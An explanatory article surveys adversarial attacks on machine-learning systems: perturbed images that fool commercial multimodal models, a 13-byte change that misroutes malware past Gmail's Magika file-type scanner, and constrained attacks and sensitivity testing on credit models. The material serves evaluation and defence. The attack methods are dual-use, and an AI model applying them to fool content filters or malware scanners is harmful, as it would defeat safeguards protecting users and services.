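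The attacker can put these questions to the target itself or to a freely available model. In the second case, the attack sends no queries to the target while it builds the picture. Everything else runs on substitutes, as in M-Attack. The table shows the success rates on 100 pairs of pictures:

| Target | M-Attack | VISTA, no queries to the target | VISTA, 121 queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
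| GPT-5 | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 64% | 70% |

The headline success rate of 97% applies only to GPT-5, where M-Attack already reached 96% with no queries at all. With a sample of 100, that one-point difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for VISTA's result runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. The gain on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too large to be chance. Most of it comes from knowing which parts of the picture are sensitive, because without that information VISTA's success rate fell from 70% to 19%. Querying a different model provided nearly all of this benefit, so the sensitive areas seem to be similar across models.

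Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on all 100 pictures against GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, and on 60 against GPT-6 Astra. Against Anthropic's models, however, its success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It isn't clear why, and the tests used different judges, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

Longer reasoning didn't help much either. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time against OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture before it answers. In one example, o3 flagged the altered area as uncertain and inspected it, but its final description still resembled the target picture.

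### What these studies count as success

A multimodal model answers in sentences, so judging an attack means deciding whether a description is close enough to what the attacker wanted. In the VISTA tests, the target model describes both the altered picture and the target picture. A second language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.3 or more counts as a success. Zhao and colleagues use the same threshold.

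A threshold of 0.3 sounds lenient, and VISTA's results depend heavily on it:

| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked the threshold against human judgement. Three people, who didn't know the automatic ratings, decided whether each of 300 descriptions matched the target. They accepted 77.7%, compared with 79.3% for the automatic method, and their decisions matched the automatic ones in 93.7% of cases. The lenient threshold therefore seems to capture what people would call a match in broad terms.

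Each target picture also had three keywords, which test whether the attack conveys detail. When GPT-5 was attacked, its description contained or implied at least one keyword for 91% of the pictures, but all three for only 22%. A broad match may be enough for an attacker who wants a filter to classify an image as a harmless beach scene. Getting an insurer's model to report a particular kind of damage to a particular car requires a much closer match, and would probably fail most of the time.

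The limit on the change was 16 of 255 brightness levels for each pixel value in all the results above. This is a little more than Ilyas and colleagues allowed in their query attacks and about a fifth of what Papernot and colleagues used on digits. Smaller limits reduce the success rate, but by very different amounts:

| Limit, in brightness levels | GPT-5 (VISTA) | Gemini-3.5-Flash (VISTA) | GPT-6 Astra (M-Attack-V2) | Grok 4.7 (M-Attack-V2) |
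|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 13% | 57% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 44% | 98% |
| 16 | 97% | 85% | 68% | 100% |

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, VISTA outperformed the attacks it was compared with only at the largest limit. At 8 levels, none of the attacks, including VISTA, succeeded more than 5% of the time.

The last row also shows how much these figures vary. M-Attack-V2's rate on GPT-6 Astra is 68% here and 60% in the main comparison, though the settings appear to be the same. On GPT-6 Luna, the paper gives 76% in one place and 58% in another. Commercial models can answer the same question differently each time, and with only 100 pictures, a gap of several points between two attacks may be due to chance.

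People can sometimes see a change of 16 levels. Zhao and colleagues showed people 25 altered pictures and 25 untouched ones and asked them to find the altered ones. At 16 levels, participants picked out 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others. At 8 levels, they picked out 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. The participants were looking for alterations, so someone scrolling past a picture would presumably notice fewer.

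### The same attack, from 21% to 89%

A third paper gives much lower figures for M-Attack. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkLLM*, ran it with one substitute, then with another, and then with both together, always with the limit of 16 levels:

| Substitutes | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller image encoder | 43% | 50% | 26% | 25% | 21% |
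| A larger image encoder | 65% | 66% | 34% | 53% | 42% |
| Both encoders | 86% | 89% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

The last row comes close to M-Attack's original results on GPT-4o, although that test used two encoders and Li and colleagues used three. The low figures, such as those in the first row, come from using a single substitute. This fits the earlier finding that a picture that fools several substitutes is more likely to fool another model.

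The success rate a paper reports for a rival attack also depends on which version the researchers chose and how much effort they put into running it. Sun and colleagues tested several versions of an older attack, AnyAttack, on GPT-4o. One succeeded 60% of the time, and another, which differed only in the formula used to train it, succeeded 7% of the time. The VISTA paper reports a 5% success rate for AnyAttack on GPT-5.

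The larger version of DarkLLM succeeded between 59% and 68% of the time on these five models, less often than M-Attack with two encoders on every one of them. But DarkLLM does not need a new search for every picture, as M-Attack does. Each search takes about 22 seconds on one consumer graphics card. With DarkLLM, the attacker trains a network once and then describes the wanted result in words. The network produces a pattern that the attacker can add to any picture.

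All these tests have the model describe a picture, and none measures harm. Rewording the request changed VISTA's success rates by at most three percentage points, but a business that uses such a model might ask narrower questions, compare the picture with other records, or have an employee look at it. Zhao and colleagues also altered chest X-rays, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 83% of them against Claude 3.7 and 97% against GPT-4o. However, the target pictures came from the same general collection as before. The test shows that an attacker can make a model describe an X-ray as an unrelated scene, which a doctor would notice at once, but not that an attacker can change one diagnosis into another.

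### Thirteen bytes and the Gmail scanner

The clearest evidence about a system in daily use comes from Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), they attacked part of the system that checks Gmail attachments for malware. They had the Gmail team's permission and sent malware only to their own accounts.

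Gmail can't run its most thorough scanners on every attachment, because they are slow and expensive. It first looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, it identifies the file type and sends the attachment to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the tools it uses to identify the type is a small neural network called Magika. An attacker who makes Magika misclassify a PDF can get the file sent to a scanner that isn't built for PDFs. This avoids the PDF scanner, which would be much harder to fool.

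The researchers had access to the model's parameters, because Google had published a version of Magika with exactly the same parameters as the one in Gmail. They guessed that the two matched and confirmed it by sending a few samples through Gmail. They could therefore compute gradients directly on the published version, without using a substitute model or sending thousands of queries. The gradient showed which bytes of a file most affected Magika's output. The researchers tried new values for those bytes, kept the change that worked best, and repeated the process.

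They first ignored whether the altered files would still open. Their test set had 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files. This works partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, however large the file is.

Malware that no longer opens is useless, so the researchers then changed only bytes that other programs ignore, such as those in comments. They tested seven common formats, including PDFs, Word documents and ZIP archives. Changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

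The 90% is the rate at which Magika gave a wrong answer. The researchers didn't measure the share of malware that got through Gmail. To test the whole system, they chose a single malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, and altered it to fool both Magika and older tools that identify file types. They also removed the ".pdf" ending from its name, because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file to their second account.

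On one version of Linux, the file still opened in a PDF viewer. On other systems, the recipient might have to restore the missing file extension first, and some people would be suspicious of a file without one. The experiment shows that one mistake by one model can let an attack through the whole system, but here the attack's success also depended on the recipient's operating system and willingness to open the file.

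### Repairing the scanner

Replacing the published parameters with private ones gives little protection against an attacker who can train enough substitute models. The researchers retrained Magika from a different random starting point and kept the result private. An attack developed on one substitute then succeeded only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. When the attacker used enough substitutes and looked for a change that fooled all of them, the attack became almost as effective as one developed on the target itself.

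Changing the network's design, or secretly shifting which parts of the file it reads, made the attack require more computing power, but neither stopped an attacker who had plenty of it. Against the secret shifts, using a large collection of substitute models still raised the attack's success rate above 90%.

Adversarial training did better against small changes but made the model less accurate on ordinary files. Training it to resist ten changed bytes lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training it to resist fifteen lowered accuracy below 90%. For a service that handles billions of messages a day, even a two-point drop means many more misrouted files. The attack still worked when the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered.

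Google adopted a fix that scrambles a file's bytes before the model sees them. The system scrambles the bytes in blocks of 16 with a secret key, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method. Changing one byte then alters several scrambled bytes in ways the attacker can't predict without the key. The model is trained on scrambled files, so it still recognises their types. Accuracy dropped as the researchers added rounds, and full encryption, which uses many rounds, would hide the patterns the model depends on. One round adds less than a microsecond of processing time per file.

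The researchers tested the repair against a simulated attacker who knew the method but not the key, and who trained 512 substitutes with different keys. This attacker succeeded 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes.

Some of the improvement over the original result, 90% with 13 bytes, comes from keeping the parameters secret rather than from the scrambling, because the first attacker had the exact parameters and the second had to rely on transfer. The many-substitute attacks on the other private models are a better comparison, and the scrambling still helps a great deal there. Part of the remaining 20% may not be due to the attack, since changing many bytes at random also causes mistakes.

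However, the number of changed bytes doesn't really limit an attacker, because nobody looks at these bytes and most common formats have room for more than 1,000 changes in the part of the file that matters. The scrambling also doesn't stop someone who steals the key, and an attacker who queries the deployed model directly does better than one who relies on transfer. Nasr and colleagues accept this. They wanted to make the file-type model strong enough that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, not to make it impossible to fool.

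### Do real attackers use these methods?

Nasr and colleagues say they know of very few cases of a real adversary using gradients to cause harm through a deployed system. They take this point from "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, who argue that criminals get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks and that companies have therefore seen little reason to defend against sophisticated ones.

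One of its case studies looked at phishing pages, which imitate a bank's or a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had marked about 4,600 pages as uncertain. About 100 of them, or roughly 2%, were adversarial, meaning altered to avoid detection. Their makers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the page, which anyone with an image editor can do without a copy of the detector.

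The sample includes only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss any page that fooled the detector into confidently classifying it as harmless. The study shows that simple tricks are in use, but better ones may have gone unnoticed.

Fraud attempts against the identity-checking company ID.me look similar. Several US states used ID.me to verify applicants for unemployment benefits by comparing a selfie with an identity document. Between June 2020 and January 2021, the company counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool the selfie check. People wore masks, held up photographs or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes. Deepfakes take some technical skill, but they work by resembling another person, and the fraudsters didn't need to know anything about ID.me's model. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

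Attackers usually have easier options because, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out, most of them don't have to keep a particular input almost unchanged. They can adjust a picture's brightness or contrast, or keep submitting ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. If a model errs on one input in twenty, finding a mistake this way takes about twenty tries on average. The elaborate methods are worthwhile only when ordinary mistakes are rare, each attempt is expensive, or somebody will inspect the input.

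Nasr and colleagues argue that Gmail was such a case. Malware writers normally have to disguise a file's behaviour, which is slow and takes expertise, whereas changing a dozen ignored bytes with the help of a published model is quick. This argument is persuasive for Magika. But their test file also had to get past the signature check and lose its ending, so an attacker would have had other work to do and might still have found it simpler to send a link.

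The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred. A file or picture that fools a model looks just like one that the model got wrong by accident. The victim may never investigate, and a company that finds an attack has little reason to publish it. The attacks have also become easier since 2022. An attacker can now download good image encoders and alter a picture in less than half a minute, without querying the target. But the 2026 results on commercial models all come from researchers' own tests, and they don't show that anyone has used these attacks for fraud.

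Lenders probably have more to fear from the simple methods. A broker who files hundreds of applications will learn which answers lead to approval, and has no reason to keep the changes small. A lender who tests only for the smallest change that flips a decision could miss these larger changes.

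## How does sensitivity analysis look for weaknesses before deployment?

A lender owns its model, so it can search for the answers that lead to approval before a dishonest broker does. Patrick Hall proposed this in *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, a 2019 article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, and called it white-hat sensitivity analysis. The owner systematically changes the model's inputs and records which values, or combinations of values, cause large swings in the prediction. Hall also suggests that owners train substitute models on their own model's predictions to see how much an outsider could learn that way.

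Hall had in mind the models that most businesses use, such as linear formulas and decision trees trained on tables of records. The article contains no experiments, and he describes it as brainstorming and says he is not a security expert. A notebook he published with the software company H2O.ai shows the procedure in practice.

### An older use in banking

Banks were using sensitivity analysis long before Hall's article, mainly to catch accidental faults. US regulators recommended it in their 2011 guidance on model risk, which the FDIC, the insurer of bank deposits, adopted in 2017. The regulators advised banks to make small changes to a model's inputs and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range, because an unexpectedly large jump can mean the model is unstable. They also advised changing several inputs at once, to reveal unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values.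 If a vendor kept a model's code secret, the bank might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis, since it would know about as much about the model as an outsider who queries a prediction API.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers ordinary predictive models. The new guidance doesn't mention sensitivity analysis by name and sets no enforceable standards. At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, as it announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks can still use sensitivity analysis, but they now largely choose which tests to run.

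*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) describes adding small amounts of noise to a model's inputs and measuring how much the predictions move. It also describes invariance tests, which alter irrelevant inputs and check that the output stays the same. Random noise is a reasonable stand-in for typing errors, but a test for attacks has to choose the most useful change, as an attacker would. In a linear model with 20 inputs, random noise typically moves the score only about 22% as far as the best-chosen change of the same Euclidean length, so a model can pass a noise test and still be easy to manipulate.

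### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input at a time and restore it before changing the next, as the loan applicant did on the lender's website. With 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, each input has 9 alternatives, so the test needs 180 predictions.

The results are easy to interpret. As *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out, if the score moves, the answer that changed must be the cause, at least for that applicant. This is probably why the NCUA, the US regulator of credit unions, tells credit unions in *Sensitivity Analysis* to change only one assumption at a time when they test their interest-rate models.

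The drawback is that an input may matter only in combination with another. Suppose a lender's model uses two yes-or-no answers, A for a savings account and B for a permanent job, each recorded as 0 or 1:

score = 0.3 + 0.4 × A × B

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant with neither a savings account nor a permanent job scores 0.3. If she claims only one of them, her score stays at 0.3. If she claims both, it rises to 0.7 and the lender approves her. A test that started from her application and changed one answer at a time would show no effect from either answer.

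This can't happen in a linear model, because each input has the same effect wherever the test starts. But *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed papers from many fields and could confirm that the model was linear in only 8% of cases, while more than half of the papers used clearly nonlinear models.

Changing one input at a time also covers very little of the space of possible inputs. The cases tested form a cross centred on the starting point. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery simulation, puts a generous upper limit on the coverage by using the smallest ball that contains the cross. With ten inputs, the ball fills 0.25% of the space. With 20 inputs, the same calculation gives about one part in 40 million.

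Repeating the single changes from many starting points improves the test and takes little computation. In a method that Max Morris published in 1991, the tester records the average effect of each input and how much that effect varies between starting points. In the example, claiming a savings account adds 0.4 for applicants with a permanent job and nothing for the others. Variation that large means that the input interacts with another or has a curved effect.

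### Individual and average response curves

An owner with real applications can use them as the starting points. For each applicant, the owner sets one answer to a range of values, leaves the rest alone and plots the score. The result is an individual response curve, known in the literature as an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Averaging the curves of n applicants gives the average response curve, or partial dependence:

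average score at value v = (1 / n) × Σ score of applicant i with this answer set to v

Suppose half of the applicants have a permanent job, and a savings account raises the score from 0.3 to 0.7 for one half of the applicants but leaves it at 0.3 for the other. The average curve rises from 0.3 to 0.5, just reaching the lender's threshold, which wrongly suggests that a savings account adds 0.2 to everyone's score. Owners therefore plot some individual curves over the average. If the individual curves have different shapes, there is an interaction that the average doesn't show.

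The curves are weaker when inputs are related, because averaging over all applicants requires the owner to score some very odd ones, such as a 21-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019) also lists accumulated local effects, a variant that changes each applicant's input only slightly from its real value and adds up the small differences in score. This shows more realistically how the model treats honest customers. The odd cases are still worth keeping in a security test, because a dishonest applicant may submit one.

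### Pairs, and why the full grid is out of reach

To find an interaction directly, the owner can change two answers together. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of answers changed at once:

| Answers changed at once | Calculation | Cases for one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 × 9 | 180 |
| Two | 190 pairs × 9 × 9 | 15,390 |
| Three | 1,140 triples × 9 × 9 × 9 | 831,060 |
| Any number (the full grid) | 10 multiplied by itself 20 times | 10²⁰ |

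An ordinary computer can score all the pairs in seconds, which would catch the combination of savings account and permanent job but miss a rule that needs three particular answers. Scoring the full grid would miss nothing at that resolution, but at a million predictions a second it would take about three million years.

A lender can make the grid much smaller by leaving out the answers applicants can't change. If an applicant can misreport only 6 of the 20 answers, there are a million combinations for each application, and the lender can try them all. This works only if the lender is right about which answers applicants can change.

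### Dividing up the variance

Pairs and triples are also too many to inspect by eye. Variance-based analysis summarises them by measuring how much of the variation in the score comes from each input and how much from combinations. The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of input A is:

first-order index of A = variance of (average score for each value of A) / total variance of the score

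It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone told you the value of A.

If the two answers in the example are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the four combinations are equally likely. Three score 0.3 and one scores 0.7, so the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.03. Applicants without a savings account score 0.3 on average, and those with one score 0.5. The variance of these two averages is 0.01, so the first-order index of A is 0.01 / 0.03, or one third. By symmetry, B's is also one third. The remaining third, which neither input explains alone, is the interaction index.

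An input's total index is its own share plus the shares of all interactions that involve it. For both A and B, it is two thirds. When an input's total index is much larger than its first-order index, the owner has reason to look for combinations that involve that input.

With many inputs, the owner estimates the indices by sampling. The owner draws two tables of N random applicants each, then, for each input, copies the first table and replaces that input's column with the one from the second. Comparing the scores of the original and the copy shows how much that input matters while the others vary from row to row. The method takes N × (number of inputs + 2) predictions, so 20 inputs and 1,000 applicants need 22,000, slightly more than all the pairs for a single applicant. Free software does the arithmetic. For example, the R package *sensobol* (2021) estimates interactions of up to three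 inputs.

The indices depend on how common each value is. Suppose only one applicant in ten has a savings account and one in ten has a permanent job. The interaction index rises to 82%, but the total variance falls from 0.03 to about 0.0016, because 99 applicants in 100 now score 0.3. An owner who looked only at the total variance would conclude that these two answers hardly matter, but a liar can still claim both and be approved, even if few honest applicants have both. Variance is an average over applicants, so it is more useful for choosing which inputs to search than for ruling out an attack.

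Sobol's method also assumes that the inputs vary independently. *Sensitivity analysis of a galaxy formation model* (2019) notes that this assumption may not hold for complex models. It often doesn't hold for credit records, because someone with a large bill in August will usually have a large one in September.

### Searching for the smallest change that flips a decision

The methods so far describe how a model behaves in general, while a directed search looks for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval. Szegedy's group posed the same problem for images. Christoph Molnar points out in his online textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* that their calculation is almost the same as the one used to produce a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have to be different for a declined applicant to be approved. A lender that already produces such explanations has most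 of the software it needs to attack its own model. It should measure each change by what it would cost a dishonest applicant, as Belavadi and colleagues did.

If the model has a gradient, the search can follow it. Otherwise the owner has to search using only predictions, and simple searches of this kind can get stuck. For example, a search that changes one answer at a time and keeps only improvements will stop immediately at an applicant with no savings account and no permanent job, because changing either answer alone doesn't raise her score.

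Searches that hold many candidates at once are less likely to stop there. Molnar describes one, differential evolution, which other researchers used to fool image classifiers by changing a single pixel. It might start with 400 random changes. In each round, it builds new candidates by combining three existing ones:

new candidate = first + 0.5 × (second − third)

The search stops when a candidate produces the wrong label or after a set number of rounds. In the savings-account example, a quarter of the random starting candidates would already contain both answers, so the search would succeed at once. With 20 inputs and a rule that needs five particular answers, it could take much longer.

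Once a search finds a change that flips the decision, someone has to judge whether it matters. The changes to worry about are easy for the applicant to make, hard for the lender to check and unrelated to whether the applicant will repay.

### Training a substitute on one's own model

Hall also proposes that the owner train simpler models on the finished model's predictions, as an attacker does to build a substitute to practise on. The aim is to find out what an attacker could learn from the predictions. Statisticians have long done something similar to save time. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) lists "metamodel-based" methods, which replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation, as one of the three main families of global sensitivity analysis.

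He suggests that owners look at several things:

- how accurately different kinds of substitute can copy the model
- which trends a linear substitute picks up in its weights
- which groups of customers a decision-tree substitute separates, and how many fall into each
- which rules the tree contains, such as how to pass for someone who gets a favourable prediction

A tree with two splits would reproduce the savings-account model's whole rule. Such a tree is also useful to the model's owner, because it may reveal a combination of inputs that nobody thought to test.

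For a fair test, the owner should train the substitute only on what the service would give an outsider. A substitute trained on full probabilities and real customer records will probably look more dangerous than one trained on a few hundred approvals and refusals. Even a substitute with low accuracy can be good enough for an attack, so the owner should also attack the substitute, send the altered inputs to the real model and count how many decisions change.

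### The credit-card notebook

In the notebook, Hall (2019) tests a model that predicts whether credit-card customers will miss their next payment. The data come from 30,000 customers in Taiwan in 2005, 22% of whom defaulted. The 23 inputs include credit limit, age, sex, and six months of bills, payments and repayment status (how many months late the customer is).

Hall trained boosted decision trees on 20,946 of the customers and kept 9,054 for testing. Given one customer who defaulted and one who did not, the model ranked the defaulter as riskier about 78% of the time. He also made the model monotonic, meaning each input can push the predicted risk in only one direction. For example, a later repayment can never lower the predicted risk. This constraint makes the model easier to explain, but it also helps an attacker because they know which way to change each input.

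He began with Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. The most recent repayment status had by far the most influence. He then plotted its average response curve over the test customers:

| Most recent repayment status | Average predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Missing | 16.5% |
| Best code in the data | 16.5% |
| Paid on time | 17.5% |
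| One month late | 26.1% |
| Two months late | 55.7% |
| Ten months late | 55.7% |

The predicted risk more than doubles between one month late and two, then stays flat, even for customers whose payments are later than any in the data. The individual curves had similar shapes, so Hall judged the average trustworthy. He worried more about the top row, where the model treats a missing status like the best one. Anyone who could get the entry left blank would look like a reliable payer.

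Hall also concluded that the model puts too much weight on this input, because its errors rose sharply when he set everyone's status to two months late or worse. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he changed the status but kept the real outcomes, so the test penalised the model for predicting default for customers who had in fact paid on time. Among customers who were actually more than three months late, he reports roughly as many defaults as payments, which is close to the model's average of 55.7%. Relying heavily on one input is still a security concern, even if that input predicts default well.

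### What the search found

For the directed search, Hall chose the customer whose prediction varied most along the response curve. She was 24, had a credit limit of 40,000 Taiwan dollars and was two months late on her payments. The model gave her a 59.5% risk of default, and she did default. Hall varied two of her repayment statuses and her two latest payments, gave each of these four inputs 10 values, and scored all 10,000 combinations. The predicted risk ranged from 2.7% to 60.9%.

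A single change produces most of the fall. Her individual response curve shows that a blank or perfect entry for the latest repayment status lowers her risk from 59.5% to 15.1%, which would reverse the decision at any approval threshold between those figures. But the bank records this entry, so an attacker would have to tamper with the bank's data or find a lender who asks applicants about their own late payments. Hall's warning that the model is vulnerable to attack through repayment status applies only if an attacker can do one of these.

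The payment amounts are less informative. Hall spaced his ten values evenly from zero to beyond the largest payment in the data. The two lowest values for the latest payment were therefore zero and about 105,700 dollars, although three quarters of customers had paid about 5,000 dollars or less. One of the lowest-risk combinations has her paying more than 528,000 dollars, 13 times her credit limit. The search shows how the model responds to payments that Hall himself calls unrealistic, but not how it would respond to an ordinary payment of 3,000 dollars. Taking the ten values from real customers' payments would have fixed this.

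Hall and Burt say a chart from the search, included in their article, shows that two low recent payments lead to strikingly high predicted risk. But for each pair of payments, Hall's code plots the highest risk across all the repayment statuses he tried, so late repayment may account for much of the effect. In a similar search over age, sex, education and marital status, Hall found smaller swings in predicted risk, though it was higher for some groups.

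Finally, Hall ran what he calls a random attack. He scored a million made-up customers whose values could go up to a third beyond the range in the data, then scored them again with 15% of the entries deleted. With entries missing, the predictions ranged from 0.1% to 99.4%, so someone who can submit any input can get almost any output. Hall concluded that missing entries change the predictions considerably.

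Hall's complete records were much less random than he intended. His code restarts the random-number generator for every input, so all 23 inputs rise and fall together. Someone with a high credit limit is also old, late with every payment and billed large amounts. The million complete records therefore lie along a single line in 23-dimensional space, and none combines, say, late payments with small bills. Deleting entries breaks this pattern, so some of the difference Hall attributes to missing data may come from the greater variety of combinations.

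Despite these faults, the procedure revealed that the model treated blank entries favourably, which an accuracy figure would not have shown. Hall recommends recording the combinations that produce extreme predictions and watching for them once the model is in use.

### What an owner can do that an outsider can't

The notebook uses far more predictions than most attackers could obtain. The response curve for repayment status alone required predictions at 26 values for each of 9,054 customers, or about 235,000 in total. Hall notes that an outsider could in principle draw the same curve through a public prediction API. An applicant who has to file a form for every prediction could not do this, and would also need a realistic sample of other people's applications to average over.

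The owner can also look inside the model. For a neural network or a logistic regression, one calculation gives the exact slope for every input, while an outsider has to estimate the slopes from queries. Hall's trees have no useful gradient, but the owner can read the thresholds at which they split. If one input varies while a customer's other inputs stay fixed, the prediction can change only at that input's thresholds. The owner can therefore find every possible response by testing one value between each neighbouring pair of thresholds, one beyond each end, and a blank. An evenly spaced grid may miss some responses because several thresholds can fall between two test values.

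Real records are probably the owner's biggest advantage over an outsider. They provide realistic starting points and show which combinations of values honest customers have. They also include true outcomes, which an outsider rarely has. Hall and Burt recommend residual analysis, which compares predictions with those outcomes. For instance, a lender can check whether people who report a telephone repay more often.

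Outsiders may still know some things better than the owner does. A broker may have learned which payslips are easy to forge and which employers never answer the lender's calls. The lender can't learn this by querying the model, so whoever decides which inputs count as mutable should ask the staff who investigate fraud.

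## What have such tests found, and what do they miss?

Once the fraud staff have said which answers an applicant can change, the lender can search for changes to those answers that would turn a refusal into an approval. But many of the resulting applications could never reach the model, so a test that counts them misstates the risk.

### Why an impossible application proves nothing

The columns of a loan record depend on one another. In the public records of Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors, the monthly instalment follows from three other columns:

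instalment = loan × r × (1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)

Here r is the monthly interest rate and T is the number of months. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332. An attack designed for images treats each column like a pixel, so it might lower the instalment to $250 and leave the other columns unchanged. The model may approve this record, but no applicant can submit it, because the lender calculates the instalment from the terms of the loan.

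Other rules concern single columns. An income can't be negative, and a loan can't be 60% for a car and 40% for a holiday if the form allows only one purpose. The applicant also can't change some columns, such as the credit bureau's records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, found that only 13 dealt with all three constraints: relations between columns, permitted values, and columns that can't be changed.

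A test that ignores the rules overstates the risk if it counts impossible records, but it may understate the risk if the search tries impossible records and misses valid ones that would also have worked.

### An overdraft model at a Luxembourg bank

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) tested a model from BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. When a payment exceeds a customer's balance, the model either approves the overdraft or passes the request to an employee, who may still approve it. The model is a random forest of 500 decision trees, and it decided 80% of the test requests correctly. An attacker can change 16 of its 46 inputs. The bank keeps the inputs secret, but the paper gives comparable examples of the rules they must satisfy, such as that a debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided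 by monthly income.

The group first tried three existing attacks. One, designed for decision trees, changed the decision on 75% of requests. The other two, which used a neural network as a substitute, changed 17% and 80%. Every altered request broke at least one rule, so the real success rate was zero. Adapting the tree attack to follow the rules didn't help, because the few valid requests it produced never changed the decision.

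The group's own search, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm, which improves many candidates at once. It starts with 40 versions of a refused request, each with random values for the 16 changeable inputs. In each round, it compares versions in pairs and keeps the better one, combines the survivors to make new versions, and changes a few values at random. The better version is the one with the lower score:

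score = 1,000 × rule violations + 100 / amount + 2 × probability of refusal + distance from the original

The large first weight makes breaking a rule the most costly fault. The amount comes next because a fraudster wants the largest possible overdraft.

The group ran the search for 10,000 rounds on each of 4,000 requests that the model had correctly refused. For 8.45% of them, it found a valid request for more than 1,000 currency units that the model approved. None of the results followed the rules when the group removed the distance from the score, and none reached 1,000 units when it removed the amount.

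This test is practical mainly for the system's owner, since it took about 24 days of computing and up to 400,000 predictions per request. The amounts requested rose to 100 million currency units, which the paper says is the most the system can authorise. A request that large from an ordinary account would presumably look suspicious, so the list of rules seems to lack one about plausible amounts.

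Ghamizi and colleagues used adversarial training to repair the model, with 4,000 of the requests it had wrongly approved. They then repeated the search from 4,000 different requests and found no successful attacks. If the search could still succeed on one request in a thousand, there would be only about a 2% chance of 4,000 failures in a row, so this attack now almost never works. But they don't report the retrained model's accuracy, and a model that refused every overdraft would have passed the same test.

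### Attacks that follow the rules and attacks that don't

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, made the method work for other kinds of data. They turned each rule into a penalty that measures how badly a record breaks it:

- for a rule that a must not exceed b, the penalty is a − b, or zero if a is smaller
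- for a rule that a must equal b, the penalty is the difference between them

If a record lists 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total, the penalty is 2.

They built two attacks that use these penalties. C-PGD follows the model's gradient, as projected gradient descent (PGD) does, but also tries to reduce the penalties. MoEvA2 is a genetic search that treats the model's decision, the distance and the rules as separate goals, so nobody has to choose weights for them.

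The tests covered Lending Club loans, network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), malware, and phishing addresses. The loan data had 47 inputs, 19 of them under the lender's control, and ten relations between inputs, seven of which were nonlinear. The botnet data had 360 relations. The table compares MoEvA2 with an older attack that ignores the rules, which was PGD for the neural networks and the tree attack for the random forests:

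| Model | Older attack, decision changed | Older attack, decision changed and record valid | MoEvA2, decision changed and record valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 22.20% | 0% | 97.48% |
| Loans, random forest | 11.86% | 0% | 41.51% |
| Botnets, neural network | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Botnets, random forest | 13.02% | 0% | 5.41% |
| Malware, random forest | 51.99% | 0% | 39.30% |
| Phishing, random forest | 11.25% | 8.50% | 31.89% |

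On the loan data, an owner who used only the older attack and discarded the invalid records would have concluded that both models were safe. Correcting the records afterwards didn't work either, because a mathematical solver could bring only 2.43% of PGD's loan records back within the rules, and the model classified all of those correctly. C-PGD succeeded on 9.85% of loans for the neural network but on none of the botnet traffic, where the many penalties probably pulled the search in conflicting directions.

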